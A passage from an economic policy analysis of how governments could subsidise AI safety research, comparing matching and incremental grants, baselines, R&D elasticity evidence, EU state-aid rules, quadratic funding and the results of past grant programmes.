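The cut-off is a baseline of about $115 million. At exactly $115 million, the developer gains about $18,000, and the government gets $33.3 million of research for $4.6 million, more than seven dollars of research for each dollar it spends. At a baseline of $116 million, the government gets none of this research.

A slightly demanding baseline gives the best value for money, but a slightly higher one achieves nothing. An agency that can't observe counterfactual spending should therefore probably set the baseline well below the cut-off and accept some windfall. Setting it $10 million too low costs only $2.5 million.

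The calculation also assumes that firms claim what they are entitled to. *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) combines tax and survey records from OECD countries and finds that fewer than half of eligible firms typically claimed R&D tax relief. Uptake was 9 percentage points lower where the relief was incremental. That difference is a correlation across general R&D schemes. A handful of frontier developers with large tax departments would be less likely to overlook a grant, though they could still decide that a small payment isn't worth an audit.

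### Subsidies that cost money and change nothing

Whether a firm spends another dollar on research depends on how much the government adds to that dollar, regardless of what it paid on earlier ones. If the 25% match covers only the first $50 million of spending, the developer in the example, which would have spent $100 million anyway, collects $12.5 million and still spends $100 million, because its next dollar earns no subsidy.

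The same cap works differently for smaller firms. A start-up that would spend $30 million without the subsidy raises its research to $40 million, just as it would under an uncapped match. One that would spend $45 million would go to $60 million under an uncapped match, but stops at $50 million, where the subsidy runs out. Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe show in the online appendix to *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending* (2020) that Canadian firms similarly clustered near the spending limit of a tax credit, beyond which research became more expensive for them.

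A cap on eligible spending can make the advertised rate misleading, because the subsidy on a firm's next dollar may be lower. In 2017, Sweden offered firms of every size a 10% R&D incentive on up to about $270,000 of eligible spending. Appelt and colleagues calculate that the subsidy on the next dollar was about 7% for the average small firm and about 4% for the average firm with 250 or more employees.

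A grant proportional to past spending has no marginal incentive at all once the past is fixed. Let P be the developer's past spending and p the percentage the government pays on it. The developer chooses this year's spending S to make

100 ln S − S + pP

as large as possible. Nothing it does this year alters pP, so the best choice is still $100 million. With p at 25% and past spending of $100 million, the government hands over $25 million and gets no additional research. A firm that is short of cash may still use the money for projects it couldn't otherwise finance, and the incentive returns if this year's spending will count towards a later grant.

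A fixed grant with a maintenance-of-effort condition also adds no research if the developer would have stayed at $100 million anyway. It can, however, prevent a cut cheaply. Suppose the developer's interest in safety has weakened, so that its benefit is now 80 ln S and it plans to cut its spending to $80 million. Keeping the other $20 million of research would bring it benefits worth about $17.9 million, so a grant of around $2.2 million is enough to persuade it to do so. That is about nine dollars of research for each public dollar. But the government would have to pay the same grant to every firm that never considered cutting.

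| Design | Public cost | Extra research | Windfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped 25% match | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $25 million |
| 25% match on the first $50 million | $12.5 million | $0 | $12.5 million |
| 25% incremental grant, baseline $100 million | $8.3 million | $33.3 million | $0 |
| 25% incremental grant, baseline $116 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 25% of past spending of $100 million | $25 million | $0 | $25 million |
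| $2.2 million fixed grant, maintenance of effort at $100 million | $2.2 million | $0 | $2.2 million |

*All rows are for the developer that would spend $100 million without a subsidy, with an elasticity of 1.*

### How strongly R&D responds to its price

All the extra research in these examples depends on the elasticity. If it is zero, neither the match nor the incremental grant buys any research, but the match still costs $25 million and the incremental grant costs nothing. For the match, the research bought per public dollar is

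(1 − (1 − s)^e)/s

This equals 1 when the elasticity is 1, whatever the share. Appelt and colleagues use a related formula, e/(1 − s(1 − e)), to calculate how much research a small increase in an existing subsidy would buy.

Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity of AI safety research spending, so the estimates below come from studies of tax credits for business R&D in general.

Such estimates are hard to make. Rao and Simcoe describe a 20% credit on a firm's first $100 of R&D. The firms that spend most are past the limit and get no credit on their next dollar, so simply comparing firms would suggest that the credit discourages research. Economists avoid this problem by studying changes in the law, or by comparing similar firms on either side of an eligibility rule.

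For a long time, the standard estimate of the price elasticity of R&D was about 1. Hall and Van Reenen (2000), in *How Effective are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that a dollar of tax credit stimulates a dollar of additional R&D, though they warned that knowledge was imperfect. Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen (2002), in *Do R&D tax credits work?*, studied tax changes in nine OECD countries between 1979 and 1997 and found that a 10% fall in the cost of R&D raised spending by just over 1% at first and just under 10% in the long run.

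That delay matters for a government that wants safety research soon. With an elasticity of 0.1, the developer in the example would raise its spending only to $102.9 million, and the match would cost $25.7 million, so each public dollar would buy 11 cents of additional research. Over the same period, an incremental grant with a baseline of $100 million would cost about $0.7 million, because it pays only for spending above the baseline.

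More recent studies of small firms find larger effects. In 2004 Canada let more small private firms claim a 35% credit, up from 20%, and raised the amount of R&D on which they could claim it. Agrawal and colleagues compared firms that became eligible with similar firms whose tax treatment did not change, and found that the newly eligible firms' total R&D rose by 17%. The rise was larger among firms that owed no tax and received the credit as a cash refund. If the after-credit cost of a dollar of R&D had fallen from 80 to 65 cents for every eligible firm, a 17% rise would imply an elasticity of about 0.76. The study's estimates range from 0.7 to 4.6, which is too wide to use for planning a budget.

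Two studies of the same British reform used different methods and reached very different estimates. In 2008 the government raised the size limits below which firms could claim a more generous tax relief. Guceri and Liu, in *Effectiveness of Fiscal Incentives for R&D* (2019), compared changes in R&D at newly eligible firms with changes at other firms and estimated an elasticity of about 1.6. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, in *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), compared firms just below the new asset limit with firms just above it. Rao and Simcoe list their result as 4.1, and a 2020 version of the paper could rule out anything below 1.1 at the usual level of statistical confidence. Both studies therefore find that these firms responded, but they leave it much less clear whether a public dollar buys one dollar of research or more than two.

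The type of data may explain some of the spread. Rao and Simcoe note that studies based on tax records tend to find larger effects than studies based on surveys or company accounts, perhaps because tax records measure eligible spending and its price more accurately. Relabelling could also make the effects in tax records look larger, since a tax return would record relabelled office costs as new R&D. Agrawal and colleagues looked for relabelling in Canada with a method like the one Chen and colleagues used in China, and found no clear evidence of it.

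### Why small-firm estimates may not fit giant developers

The Canadian firms averaged about $1.2 million in revenue. A leading AI developer can take in thousands of times that in a single quarter. The best evidence on large firms is much less encouraging.

Appelt and colleagues assembled R&D records from 19 OECD countries for 2000 to 2021. Confidentiality rules kept them from pooling the records, so they ran the same analysis inside each country and grouped firms by industry and size. They then measured how much each group's R&D changed when changes in the law altered the price of R&D, after allowing for the many firms that never claimed. The elasticity was 1.3 for small firms, 1.0 for medium-sized firms and 0.3 for firms with 250 or more employees, though the figure for large firms was not statistically distinguishable from zero. For large firms in especially research-heavy groups, the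 elasticity was essentially zero.

Large firms were about 12% of the companies doing R&D but did around 70% of it. Appelt and colleagues conclude that, mainly for this reason, a dollar of tax relief brings about 60 cents of additional R&D on average, well below what the small-firm studies suggest. Rao and Simcoe list somewhat higher numbers from the same research project, including 50 cents for large firms, but the ranking by firm size is the same.

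The most likely explanation is that small firms have more trouble borrowing. Banks lend more readily against a laboratory building than against staff salaries, so the gap in response between small and large firms should be wide for salaries and materials and narrow for buildings and machinery. Appelt and colleagues found this pattern. Younger firms, which also find it harder to borrow, responded more than older ones. A developer that can raise billions of dollars from investors doesn't have this problem, so a subsidy would affect it only by lowering the price of research.

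Research-heavy firms may also have less room to adjust their R&D spending. An ordinary manufacturer can do its own R&D or buy new machines built on someone else's. A pharmaceutical company has to do research regardless of tax incentives, and the same is probably true of a company that trains frontier models.

Ignaszak, Robbins and Sedláček (2025), in *The Bang for the Buck*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about firms of this kind. They derive each firm's responsiveness from the ratio of its R&D to its profits, and find that responsive firms among listed US companies tend to be larger and faster-growing. A subsidy aimed at young, fast-growing firms would raise economic growth by almost three times as much per dollar as a subsidy for all firms. They also find that easier credit accounts for little of the effect.

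A leading AI developer is large, young, fast-growing and heavy on research, so it doesn't fit either description neatly. For safety research, the estimates from Appelt and colleagues seem the better guide because they measure what happened to R&D spending after the law changed. Ignaszak and colleagues measure how a firm's growth responds, and they assume that the firm does research because research raises its profits. The safety research that most needs a subsidy doesn't raise profits. Still, a category that starts at 250 employees contains very few companies like Anthropic or OpenAI.

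A developer that has already hired everyone it can and is using all its chips may be unable to expand its total research much, but it can still move a team from one project to another. A subsidy for safety research could therefore raise safety spending by a larger percentage than a general R&D credit raises total R&D spending. Agrawal and colleagues found a similar difference within R&D budgets, where spending on outside contractors responded more strongly than spending on wages. If developers behaved the same way, contracts with independent safety laboratories would grow first.

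The table applies several of these estimates to the $100 million developer.

| Elasticity | Source of the estimate | Total research | Cost of match | Research bought per dollar of match | Cost of incremental grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Roughly, large research-heavy firms (Appelt and colleagues) | $100 million | $25 million | $0 | $0 |
| 0.3 | Large firms (Appelt and colleagues) | $109 million | $27.3 million | $0.33 | $2.3 million |
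| 1 | Reviews of older studies (Hall and van Reenen) | $133.3 million | $33.3 million | $1 | $8.3 million |
| 1.6 | Smaller British firms (Guceri and Liu) | $158.5 million | $39.6 million | $1.48 | $14.6 million |
| 4.1 | The same British reform (Dechezleprêtre and colleagues) | $325.3 million | $81.3 million | $2.77 | $56.3 million |

*All rows use a share of 25% and, for the incremental grant, a baseline of $100 million.*

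At an elasticity of 0.3, the match reduces the developer's own spending from $100 million to $81.8 million, so about two-thirds of the public money replaces money the developer would have spent itself. An incremental grant avoids this, but an unresponsive developer gains little from taking part and declines the grant once the baseline exceeds about $104 million, compared with $115 million at an elasticity of 1. With an unresponsive developer, a baseline therefore saves a larger part of the match's cost, but the agency has to set it more accurately.

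A subsidy with a low return per public dollar can still be worthwhile. Rao and Simcoe note that a government may reasonably pay more for research than the research costs if others gain enough from it. If each public dollar produces 33 cents of extra research, taxpayers who place no value on the developer's windfall would need each extra dollar of research to be worth about $3 to them. Research that made a catastrophe even slightly less likely could easily be worth that much, but routine product testing would not be.

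These formulas must also use the share the firm actually receives. Coughter, summarising a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that young, innovative firms running at a loss get a third less value from the United States research credit than the national average, a shortfall that a cash grant avoids. If a shortfall of that size cut the value of a 25% credit to 16.7%, the developer with an elasticity of 1 would raise its research to $120 million instead of $133.3 million.

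### When the subsidy raises pay

Nearly all these studies measure spending, and a firm can spend more on research without getting more of it. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, notes that most R&D spending goes to salaries and that the number of scientists changes slowly because training one takes years. When the government pays for more research, employers compete for existing scientists, and part of the money goes to higher pay for the same work.

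Goolsbee tested this with United States survey data on the earnings of scientists and engineers, and found that federal R&D spending raised their pay significantly. The effect was strongest in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article that discusses the paper, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers saw no such increase. Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of R&D policy's effects may be 30% to 50% too high. On that basis, the $33.3 million of extra spending in the example would buy only $22 million to $26 million of extra research.

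Later evidence on whether R&D tax policies increase innovation is mixed. *How Does Corporate Tax Policy Influence Innovation?*, a white paper from the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center, finds that these policies raise R&D spending but have much more limited effects on innovation. Higher pay and relabelling are possible reasons. Rao and Simcoe, however, report that patents generally rise along with R&D, at a plausible cost per patent. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also found more patenting among the British firms, with no sign that the patents were of lower quality.

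In a field with few qualified people, the effect could be larger than Goolsbee found. Suppose a subsidy covers every employer of safety researchers, nobody new can enter the field in the short run, and each employer splits its budget evenly between pay and computing. A developer that raises its budget from $100 million to $133.3 million then pays the same staff $66.7 million instead of $50 million. Half of the new spending buys no additional work, and the other half buys computing, which helps only if the researchers lacked the chips to run all their experiments.

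Higher pay also increases the subsidy, even if the team does no more research. If salaries rise by 10% across a team that costs $100 million, an incremental grant counts the extra $10 million as new research and pays $2.5 million for it. A match pays the same amount.

Employers outside the scheme also lose out. Goolsbee's example is a computer manufacturer that pays more for electrical engineers because federal projects are hiring them. In AI safety, the equivalents would be universities, non-profit laboratories and government testing bodies, none of which could claim a subsidy designed for companies. If a researcher leaves one of them for a subsidised developer, the developer's reported safety research goes up, but the field's total may not change.

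But safety research may find recruits more easily than physics did. Engineers who work on making models more capable already have many of the necessary skills and could switch to safety within months. Higher pay for safety work would then attract new people, not just reward those already there. AI agents that do part of the research would also ease the shortage, but they need chips, and a subsidy can bid up the price of scarce chips as well as salaries.

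Matching and incremental grants both subsidise demand for researchers. The alternative, which Romer (2001) considers in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, is to subsidise supply. Where a shortage of qualified people limits research, a government might get more of it by first paying for doctoral places and retraining, then phasing in the company subsidy as those people become available.

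## Setting up a matching grant: rate, cap and choice of projects

### What share to pay

A matching grant has to be large enough to change a company's decision. In the example at the start, a developer turned down a $10 million project that would have been worth $6 million to it and $16 million to its rivals. With a subsidy share of 25%, the developer would pay $7.5 million and would still decline. It goes ahead only once the share passes 40%. The smallest share that works is

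s = 1 − v/c

where c is the project's cost and v is what the project is worth to the developer. A project worth $9 million to the developer needs a share of 10%, and one worth $1 million needs 90%.

A single rate therefore overpays for work close to a product and leaves exploratory work unfunded. The agency can't observe v, but it can pay a higher share for research further from the market, as under European Union (EU) law.

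EU governments normally need the European Commission's approval before they subsidise a company. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 651/2014* (2014), or the General Block Exemption Regulation, waives that step for aid that meets set conditions. More than 80% of the state aid EU governments gave for research in 2024 went through this route, according to Lexxion's *The 2025 Edition of the State Aid Scoreboard* (2026). The regulation caps the share a government may pay for each type of research.

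| Type of research | Aim | Large firm | Large firm that publishes its results widely | Small firm that publishes its results widely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research | New knowledge with no commercial use in view | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Industrial research | New knowledge for future products or services | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Experimental development | New or improved products built from existing knowledge | 25% | 40% | 60% |

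Basic interpretability work might count as fundamental research, while a filter that stops one chatbot from answering questions about weapons would probably count as experimental development. The 15 extra points for publishing suit a subsidy meant to pay for spillovers. A firm can also earn them by licensing its results at a market price to any interested party in the European Economic Area, or by collaborating with a research organisation that bears at least 10% of the costs and may publish its own results. An AI safety agency would need a similar bonus for sharing results confidentially, because some findings are dangerous to publish.

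These shares are ceilings. At 100% the company contributes nothing, and the agency loses a useful signal, because a company that pays even a tenth of the cost has some reason to drop a hopeless project. The category also matters to the applicant, since a large firm that persuades officials its €10 million project is industrial research and not experimental development raises its maximum grant from €2.5 million to €5 million. Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER* explains that the draft of the next regulation adds a combined category, applied research, so that governments need not separate the two. The current regulation expires at the end of December 2026. The European Commission planned to replace it on 1 January 2027, and Legal 500's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), published in late November, still gave early 2027 as the expected date.

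### Limits on each grant and on the whole budget

Governments usually limit what one company can draw. A limit on total eligible spending has the drawback, already described, that a developer above it gets no subsidy on its next dollar. The EU instead limits the aid for each project. The exemption covers up to €55 million per company for a project that is mainly fundamental research, €35 million for industrial research and €25 million for experimental development. Above these amounts, the government has to notify the Commission and wait for a decision. The regulation forbids splitting a project to stay under these limits.

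For a large developer, the limit in euros can matter more than the percentage. Suppose it plans a €60 million industrial research project and will publish the results. A share of 65% would come to €39 million, which is over the limit, so the government would have to ask for approval or cut the share to about 58%.

The agency also needs a rule for when claims exceed its budget. Suppose a legislature sets aside $200 million for a 25% match and companies submit $1.6 billion of eligible spending, which would cost $400 million. The agency could pay every claim at half the promised rate, but companies would learn the true rate only after they had spent the money. With an elasticity of 1, a developer that would spend $100 million on research without a subsidy would spend $133.3 million if it expected a 25% match, but only $114.3 million if it expected 12.5%. Paying claims in the order they arrive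 keeps the rate certain, but it favours companies that have their paperwork ready first. A safer approach is to commit money to approved projects at a fixed rate and stop approving them when the budget runs out.

If a research aid scheme costs more than €150 million a year on average, its exemption under the EU regulation lapses after six months unless the Commission assesses a plan for evaluating the scheme and extends the exemption. The draft successor regulation drops this requirement. That may be reasonable for familiar industrial programmes, but a new AI safety subsidy should still be subject to it, since nobody has measured how developers respond to such a subsidy.

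### Paying only for projects that have not begun

A match on a company's whole safety budget pays for projects that are already running. If the government pays only for new projects, the money already committed to existing ones acts as an implicit baseline. It reduces windfall in the same way as an explicit baseline, but nobody has to calculate it from old accounts.

But the hidden baseline shrinks as old projects end. Take the developer that would spend $100 million a year without a subsidy and $133.3 million with a 25% match. Suppose its projects last three years and a third of them finish each year.

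| Year of the scheme | Spending on projects begun earlier | Spending on eligible projects | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $66.7 million | $66.7 million | $16.7 million |
| 2 | $33.3 million | $100 million | $25 million |
| 3 | $0 | $133.3 million | $33.3 million |

By the third year, the rule saves no money compared with matching the whole budget, because the company would have replaced its finished projects anyway. If projects last six months, as many AI experiments do, the saving is gone within half a year.

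The EU has a new-projects rule, which it calls *incentive effect*. A company has to apply in writing before work starts, with a description of the project, its dates and location, a list of costs, and the amount of public money it needs. Work starts with the first commitment that makes the investment irreversible, such as a binding equipment order. Feasibility studies don't count. This definition suits a factory better than a laboratory that already has its chips and staff, where a researcher can begin a project without ordering anything.

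Applying for a grant before starting work proves very little about what the company would have done without the money. When a government gives a large company aid outside any general scheme, the regulation also requires it to check, before granting the aid, that the company's documents show a material increase in the project's scope, the company's spending on it or its speed of completion. A developer might submit two versions of a research plan, one with the grant and one without. The developer writes both, but auditors could compare the version without the grant with earlier budget papers.

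A large company that applies under a general scheme doesn't have to supply this evidence. The regulation also presumes that a tax credit has an incentive effect if companies receive it automatically under objective criteria. An AI safety programme would do better to require the evidence from every large applicant, since leading developers are the most likely to have funded the work anyway.

### Entitlement or competition

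Under an open entitlement, every eligible project gets the match. Companies can plan around it, and officials don't need to judge which ideas are best. In a competition, the agency can refuse weak projects and keep to its budget, but it may also pick projects so promising that the company would have paid for them itself. The agency should therefore score projects partly on whether they would go ahead without the grant.

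How tightly the agency defines the topics also matters. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) studied research grants from the United States Air Force, which ran two kinds of competition at the same time: conventional ones, in which officials specified the technology they wanted, and open ones, in which firms proposed their own ideas. The study compared applicants that scored just high enough to win with those that just missed. Winning an open competition raised a firm's chances of attracting venture capital and of patenting, while winning a conventional one had no measurable benefit on either count. The grants were small and required no match, and the open competitions attracted different firms, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that a safety programme should not specify every research question in advance.

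A competition also depends on reviewers who can recognise good safety research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, using proposals for empirical AI safety studies. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only the judgements they were highly confident in, which left 92 pairs of proposals with a preferred one in each. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Anthropic's model Fable 5 and 50% for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, the model's result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so it may have done little better than chance.

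The 77% probably overstates how well reviewers would agree in a real competition, where many proposals are close in quality and nobody removes the uncertain judgements. On the other hand, a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the experts spent only about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, and thought that both the people and the model could do better with more resources. The benchmark measures which proposal experts prefer, but nobody yet knows which project would produce more useful research.

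Reviewers in other fields disagree too. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 AI-generated research proposals on general topics, and their scores correlated at 0.56, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Scores from the three best AI judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. Models did relatively better in this study than in Baig and colleagues' test, but the two studies used different measures.

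A well-written proposal is now weaker evidence of good research than it used to be. *LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding* (2026) examined companies' applications to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, and found signs of AI-modified text in around 40% of the abstracts. An AI safety agency should expect at least as high a share in applications from companies that make LLMs.

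When reviewers agree this little, the difference between the tenth- and eleventh-ranked proposals is mostly noise. An agency could use reviewers to reject clearly weak projects, then fund the rest, or draw lots among them if the money runs short. For a €30 million project, the agency can afford to pay several reviewers for a week each.

### Letting developers choose through quadratic funding

Another way to choose projects is to see which ones several developers are willing to pay for. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes this as part of a compulsory government insurance programme. Developers of the largest models would pay fees that reflect the risk of disaster, and the government would use the revenue to top up their contributions to safety research. The top-up follows a formula known as *quadratic funding*, from Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl's *A Flexible Design for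 Funding Public Goods* (2019):

project total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Each c is one developer's contribution. If four developers give $1 million each, the square roots add up to 4 and the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the square root is 2 and the project gets $4 million, with nothing from the government. The subsidy share depends on how many developers want the result. With n equal contributors it is 1 − 1/n, or 50% for two developers and 75% for four.

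The formula is meant to correct for spillovers. When a developer adds a dollar, the project total rises by the sum of all the square roots divided by that developer's own. In the four-developer example, each extra dollar therefore brings the project four dollars. Let v be the value to one developer of another dollar spent on the project. The developer keeps contributing until

v × (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)/√c = 1

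or, rearranged, until v equals its own square root as a fraction of the sum. These fractions add up to 1 across all the developers. So the project grows until its last dollar is worth exactly one dollar to the contributors taken together, which is the efficient amount for research they all share. An ordinary match at one fixed rate reaches this point only by luck.

Quadratic funding counts only the benefits to contributors, so it leaves out people who might die in an AI disaster but contribute nothing. Trout relies on the insurance fees to account for their interests, since a developer that pays more when its models are riskier has a reason to fund research that lowers the risk. Without the fees, quadratic funding would direct money to problems that bother several developers, such as embarrassing jailbreaks, and could neglect catastrophic risks that developers have little reason to spend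 money on.

The scheme is also easy to exploit. A developer with $4 million could pass $1 million through each of four companies it controls and turn a $4 million project into a $16 million one. Several developers could get the same result by trading support. Suppose four developers each have $4 million for a project of their own. The government adds nothing if each funds only its own project, but if each splits its $4 million equally among all four projects, every project receives $16 million and the government pays $48 million.

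Trout acknowledges both dangers and says the mechanism would need basic defences against them. Fake contributors should be fairly easy to catch among a handful of well-known companies. Collusion is harder to police, because four developers who honestly value each other's research would make the same payments as four who collude. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and is an investor in Anthropic, so an agency would also have to decide whether contributions from those two companies count as independent. The agency could cap the top-up on any project, though a cap would also weaken the incentive when many developers honestly want the same work.

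Quadratic funding might therefore suit a small pool for shared tools, such as a set of dangerous-capability tests, with an outside laboratory doing the work. It would be risky as the main way to fund research inside the developers.

### Cash, staff time and computing as the company's share

Any matching grant needs a rule for what counts as the company's contribution. Cash is the easiest to check, especially when it goes to an independent laboratory. Contributions in kind, such as equipment or staff time, allow start-ups with little cash to take part, but they have two drawbacks: someone has to value them, and a developer can pledge researchers who were already going to work on the project.

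The United States federal rule, eCFR's *§ 200.306 Cost sharing*, accepts cash and in-kind contributions. They must be verifiable from the recipient's records, necessary and reasonable for the project, and allowable under federal cost principles. The recipient can't count the same contribution towards two federal awards, and normally can't use money from one award as its share of another. Contributions must also appear in the approved budget if the agency requires it. The Defense Department applies much the same tests in eCFR's *§ 34.13 Cost sharing or matching*.

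The value counted for computing depends on who supplies it. A recipient values its own services and property under the federal cost principles, while equipment lent by a third party can count for up to its fair rental value. At the chip prices in the earlier example, a one-to-one match could pay more than twice as much for computing on chips lent by a cloud company as for the same computing on the developer's own chips. An AI safety programme should use one price for both, particularly when the cloud company owns shares in the developer. The EU regulation is stricter about equipment and generally counts only its depreciation while the project uses it.

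Federal agencies also can't favour research applicants who volunteer to pay a larger share, unless a statute or agency regulation allows this and the call for proposals explains it. eCFR states that such voluntary offers are "not expected" under research grants. The rule protects applicants with good ideas and little money, but it prevents the agency from learning how much a rich developer would pay. An agency that wants frontier developers to contribute matching funds should therefore make this an explicit condition for all of them.

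### Paying in advance or on proof of spending

The government takes the least risk by paying after an auditor has checked the bills. Leading developers can wait for the money, but a start-up may have to borrow. At 10% interest, a $1 million grant that arrives 18 months after the spending is worth about $867,000 to the start-up. If nobody will lend it the money, it can't begin the project and never receives the grant.

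Advance payment solves that problem, but the government may lose its money if the company fails or drops the research. One compromise is to pay a first instalment on approval and the rest as the company reaches agreed milestones. A government can also pay in advance and ask for the money back if the project succeeds. The EU regulation encourages this by raising its limits on aid per project by half for repayable advances with adequate interest. Repayment makes less sense for safety research that produces no revenue, since the company may have no money to repay the advance even if the research succeeds.

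### How firms responded to research grants

Economists have not closely evaluated any grant programme that paid for AI safety research. Many of the grants they have evaluated required no match, so those studies show how firms respond to public money but not how they respond to a particular matching rate.

*The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D* (Wallsten, 2000) provides the best-known evidence of crowding out. It covers the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which United States agencies give grants to small firms with no general requirement to match them. Firms that do a lot of research win more grants, so comparing winners with other firms would make the grants look more effective than they are. Wallsten used differences in the amount of grant money available to different kinds of firm to separate the effect of a grant from the quality of its recipient.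 Each grant dollar replaced about one dollar of the firm's own research spending, although this estimate comes from a small sample. The grants did not raise employment.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found much better results in the Department of Energy's part of the same programme. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, so Howell could compare firms just above and just below the cut-off. A first-stage grant of about $150,000, with no match required, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%. It also increased patenting and revenue, with the largest effects among firms that had most trouble raising money. The second-stage grants, of about $1 million, achieved far less. Howell's evidence suggests that the early grants helped because firms used them to build prototypes, which reduced investors' uncertainty about the technology.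 These results don't directly contradict Wallsten's, because Wallsten measured firms' research spending rather than their later funding, patenting and revenue.

Some American states add their own money to these federal grants. This is often called matching, but the state provides the match and the firm pays nothing. Lanahan and Feldman (2018) studied the top-ups in Kentucky and North Carolina by comparing award winners on either side of the state borders, and found that the benefits varied between groups of firms. In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) relied on the fact that firms in some states received more money for reasons unrelated to their research. They found that for every patent produced by the Energy Department's grant recipients, other inventors who benefited from their work produced about three more. Safety findings may spread differently,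 since companies seldom patent them and sometimes keep them secret, but the result supports paying for research whose benefits go mostly to others.

Programmes that made the firm pay part of the cost have also had mixed results. Israel's Ministry of Industry and Trade typically covered up to half of an approved research budget and collected royalties if the product succeeded. *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?* (Lach 2002) compared changes in research spending at subsidised and unsubsidised manufacturers in the 1990s. A shekel of subsidy led small firms to spend 11 more shekels of their own, an effect too large for any government to count on repeating. The estimated effect on large firms was negative but not statistically significant. Because large firms received most of the money, the average gain was only 0.23 shekels of company spending per shekel of subsidy, which was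 not statistically significant either.

*Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (Bronzini and Iachini, 2014) studied a programme in northern Italy that paid up to 50% of the cost of industrial research and 25% of the cost of development, the same basic shares as in the EU table. A project needed at least 75 points out of 100 to win funding, and the study compared firms on either side of that score. Overall, the winners did not invest significantly more than the losers. But the smaller firms increased their investment by about as much as they received, while the larger ones did not increase theirs. The larger firms had to pay at least half of each project's cost, but this didn't prevent crowding out, because they could meet the requirement with money they were going to spend anyway.

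The size of the grant matters too. *The Effect of R&D Subsidies on Private R&D* (Görg and Strobl, 2007) compares changes in spending at Irish manufacturing plants that received grants with changes at similar plants that didn't. Irish grants generally covered only part of a project's cost. Among domestically owned plants, small grants increased private research spending, but very large ones may have crowded it out. Grants of any size had no clear effect on private spending at foreign-owned plants, which usually belonged to multinational companies with their own money.

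A later European programme shows that a match need not discourage small firms. The EU's SME Instrument normally paid 70% of a project's cost, and the firm had to find the rest. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2022) compared applicants just above and just below the funding line. The grants increased investment, patenting and later fundraising, and the pattern suggested that they worked mainly by easing a shortage of finance.

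Firms can often claim a tax credit as well as a grant. Pless (2019), in *Are 'Complementary Policies' Substitutes?*, found that in Britain, where grants covered part of a project's cost, more generous tax credits made grants more effective for small firms and less effective for larger ones. An agency that offers a safety grant to a company already claiming a research credit should work out the combined subsidy share. If a 50% grant and a 20% credit both apply to the full cost, the company pays 30 cents of each dollar.

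Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, combined 52 studies of subsidies, with and without a required match, in many countries. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results, they rejected the idea that public money merely replaces private spending, but found no evidence that it draws out much more of it. On average, then, a public dollar buys roughly one dollar of extra research, the same as a match buys when the elasticity is 1.

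The average is a poor guide for an AI safety programme because the results differ so much by firm size, as they do for tax credits. Small firms' difficulty in raising money again seems to explain much of the gap between small and large firms. Even the larger firms in the Italian study were tiny compared with a leading AI developer, so the evidence gives no reason to expect a simple match to make such a developer do much more research.

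A single set of terms is therefore unlikely to suit both small laboratories and leading developers. For a start-up or an independent safety laboratory, a grant that covers a high share of project costs, with a modest cap and some payment in advance, would deal with the shortage of money. For a leading developer, the funder needs to test whether the grant changes the developer's plans, and requiring it to pay half the cost doesn't show that.

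## Setting the baseline for an indexed grant

The spending the government uses for comparison determines how well a baseline limits windfall and whether research done this year makes it harder to earn a grant later.

### Five possible baselines

Suppose a developer spent $30 million, $40 million and $80 million on safety research in the last three years and spends $100 million this year. Over the same period its total R&D budget grew from $500 million to $2 billion. The table applies five baselines to the same 25% incremental grant.

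| Baseline | Level | Grant | Marginal incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in a fixed year (three years ago) | $30 million | $17.5 million | 25% |
| Average of the last three years | $50 million | $12.5 million | 4.3% |
| Half of that average | $25 million | $18.75 million | 14.6% |
| The firm's own safety share of R&D three years ago (6%) | $120 million | $0 | 0% |
| Other developers' average safety share of R&D (4%) | $80 million | $5 million | 25% |

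*The last column uses a 10% discount rate and assumes that the firm stays on the same side of the baseline in later years.*

A developer's current spending can't change a fixed-year baseline, so the next dollar it spends on safety research earns the full 25 cents. This rule favours companies that did little safety research in the chosen year, because a rival that had already built a large team permanently keeps a higher baseline. The rule also works less well over time, because a fast-growing firm's spending soon far exceeds its baseline and the grant becomes little different from a matching grant.

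A rolling average stays up to date, but it rewards only recent growth. If the developer's spending levelled off at $100 million, its grants would shrink for two years and then stop, even though it would still be doing more than three times as much research as it once did. Using half of the average as the baseline lets almost every firm qualify, even one that has just cut its research by a third, but the government then pays for a lot of research that firms would have done anyway.

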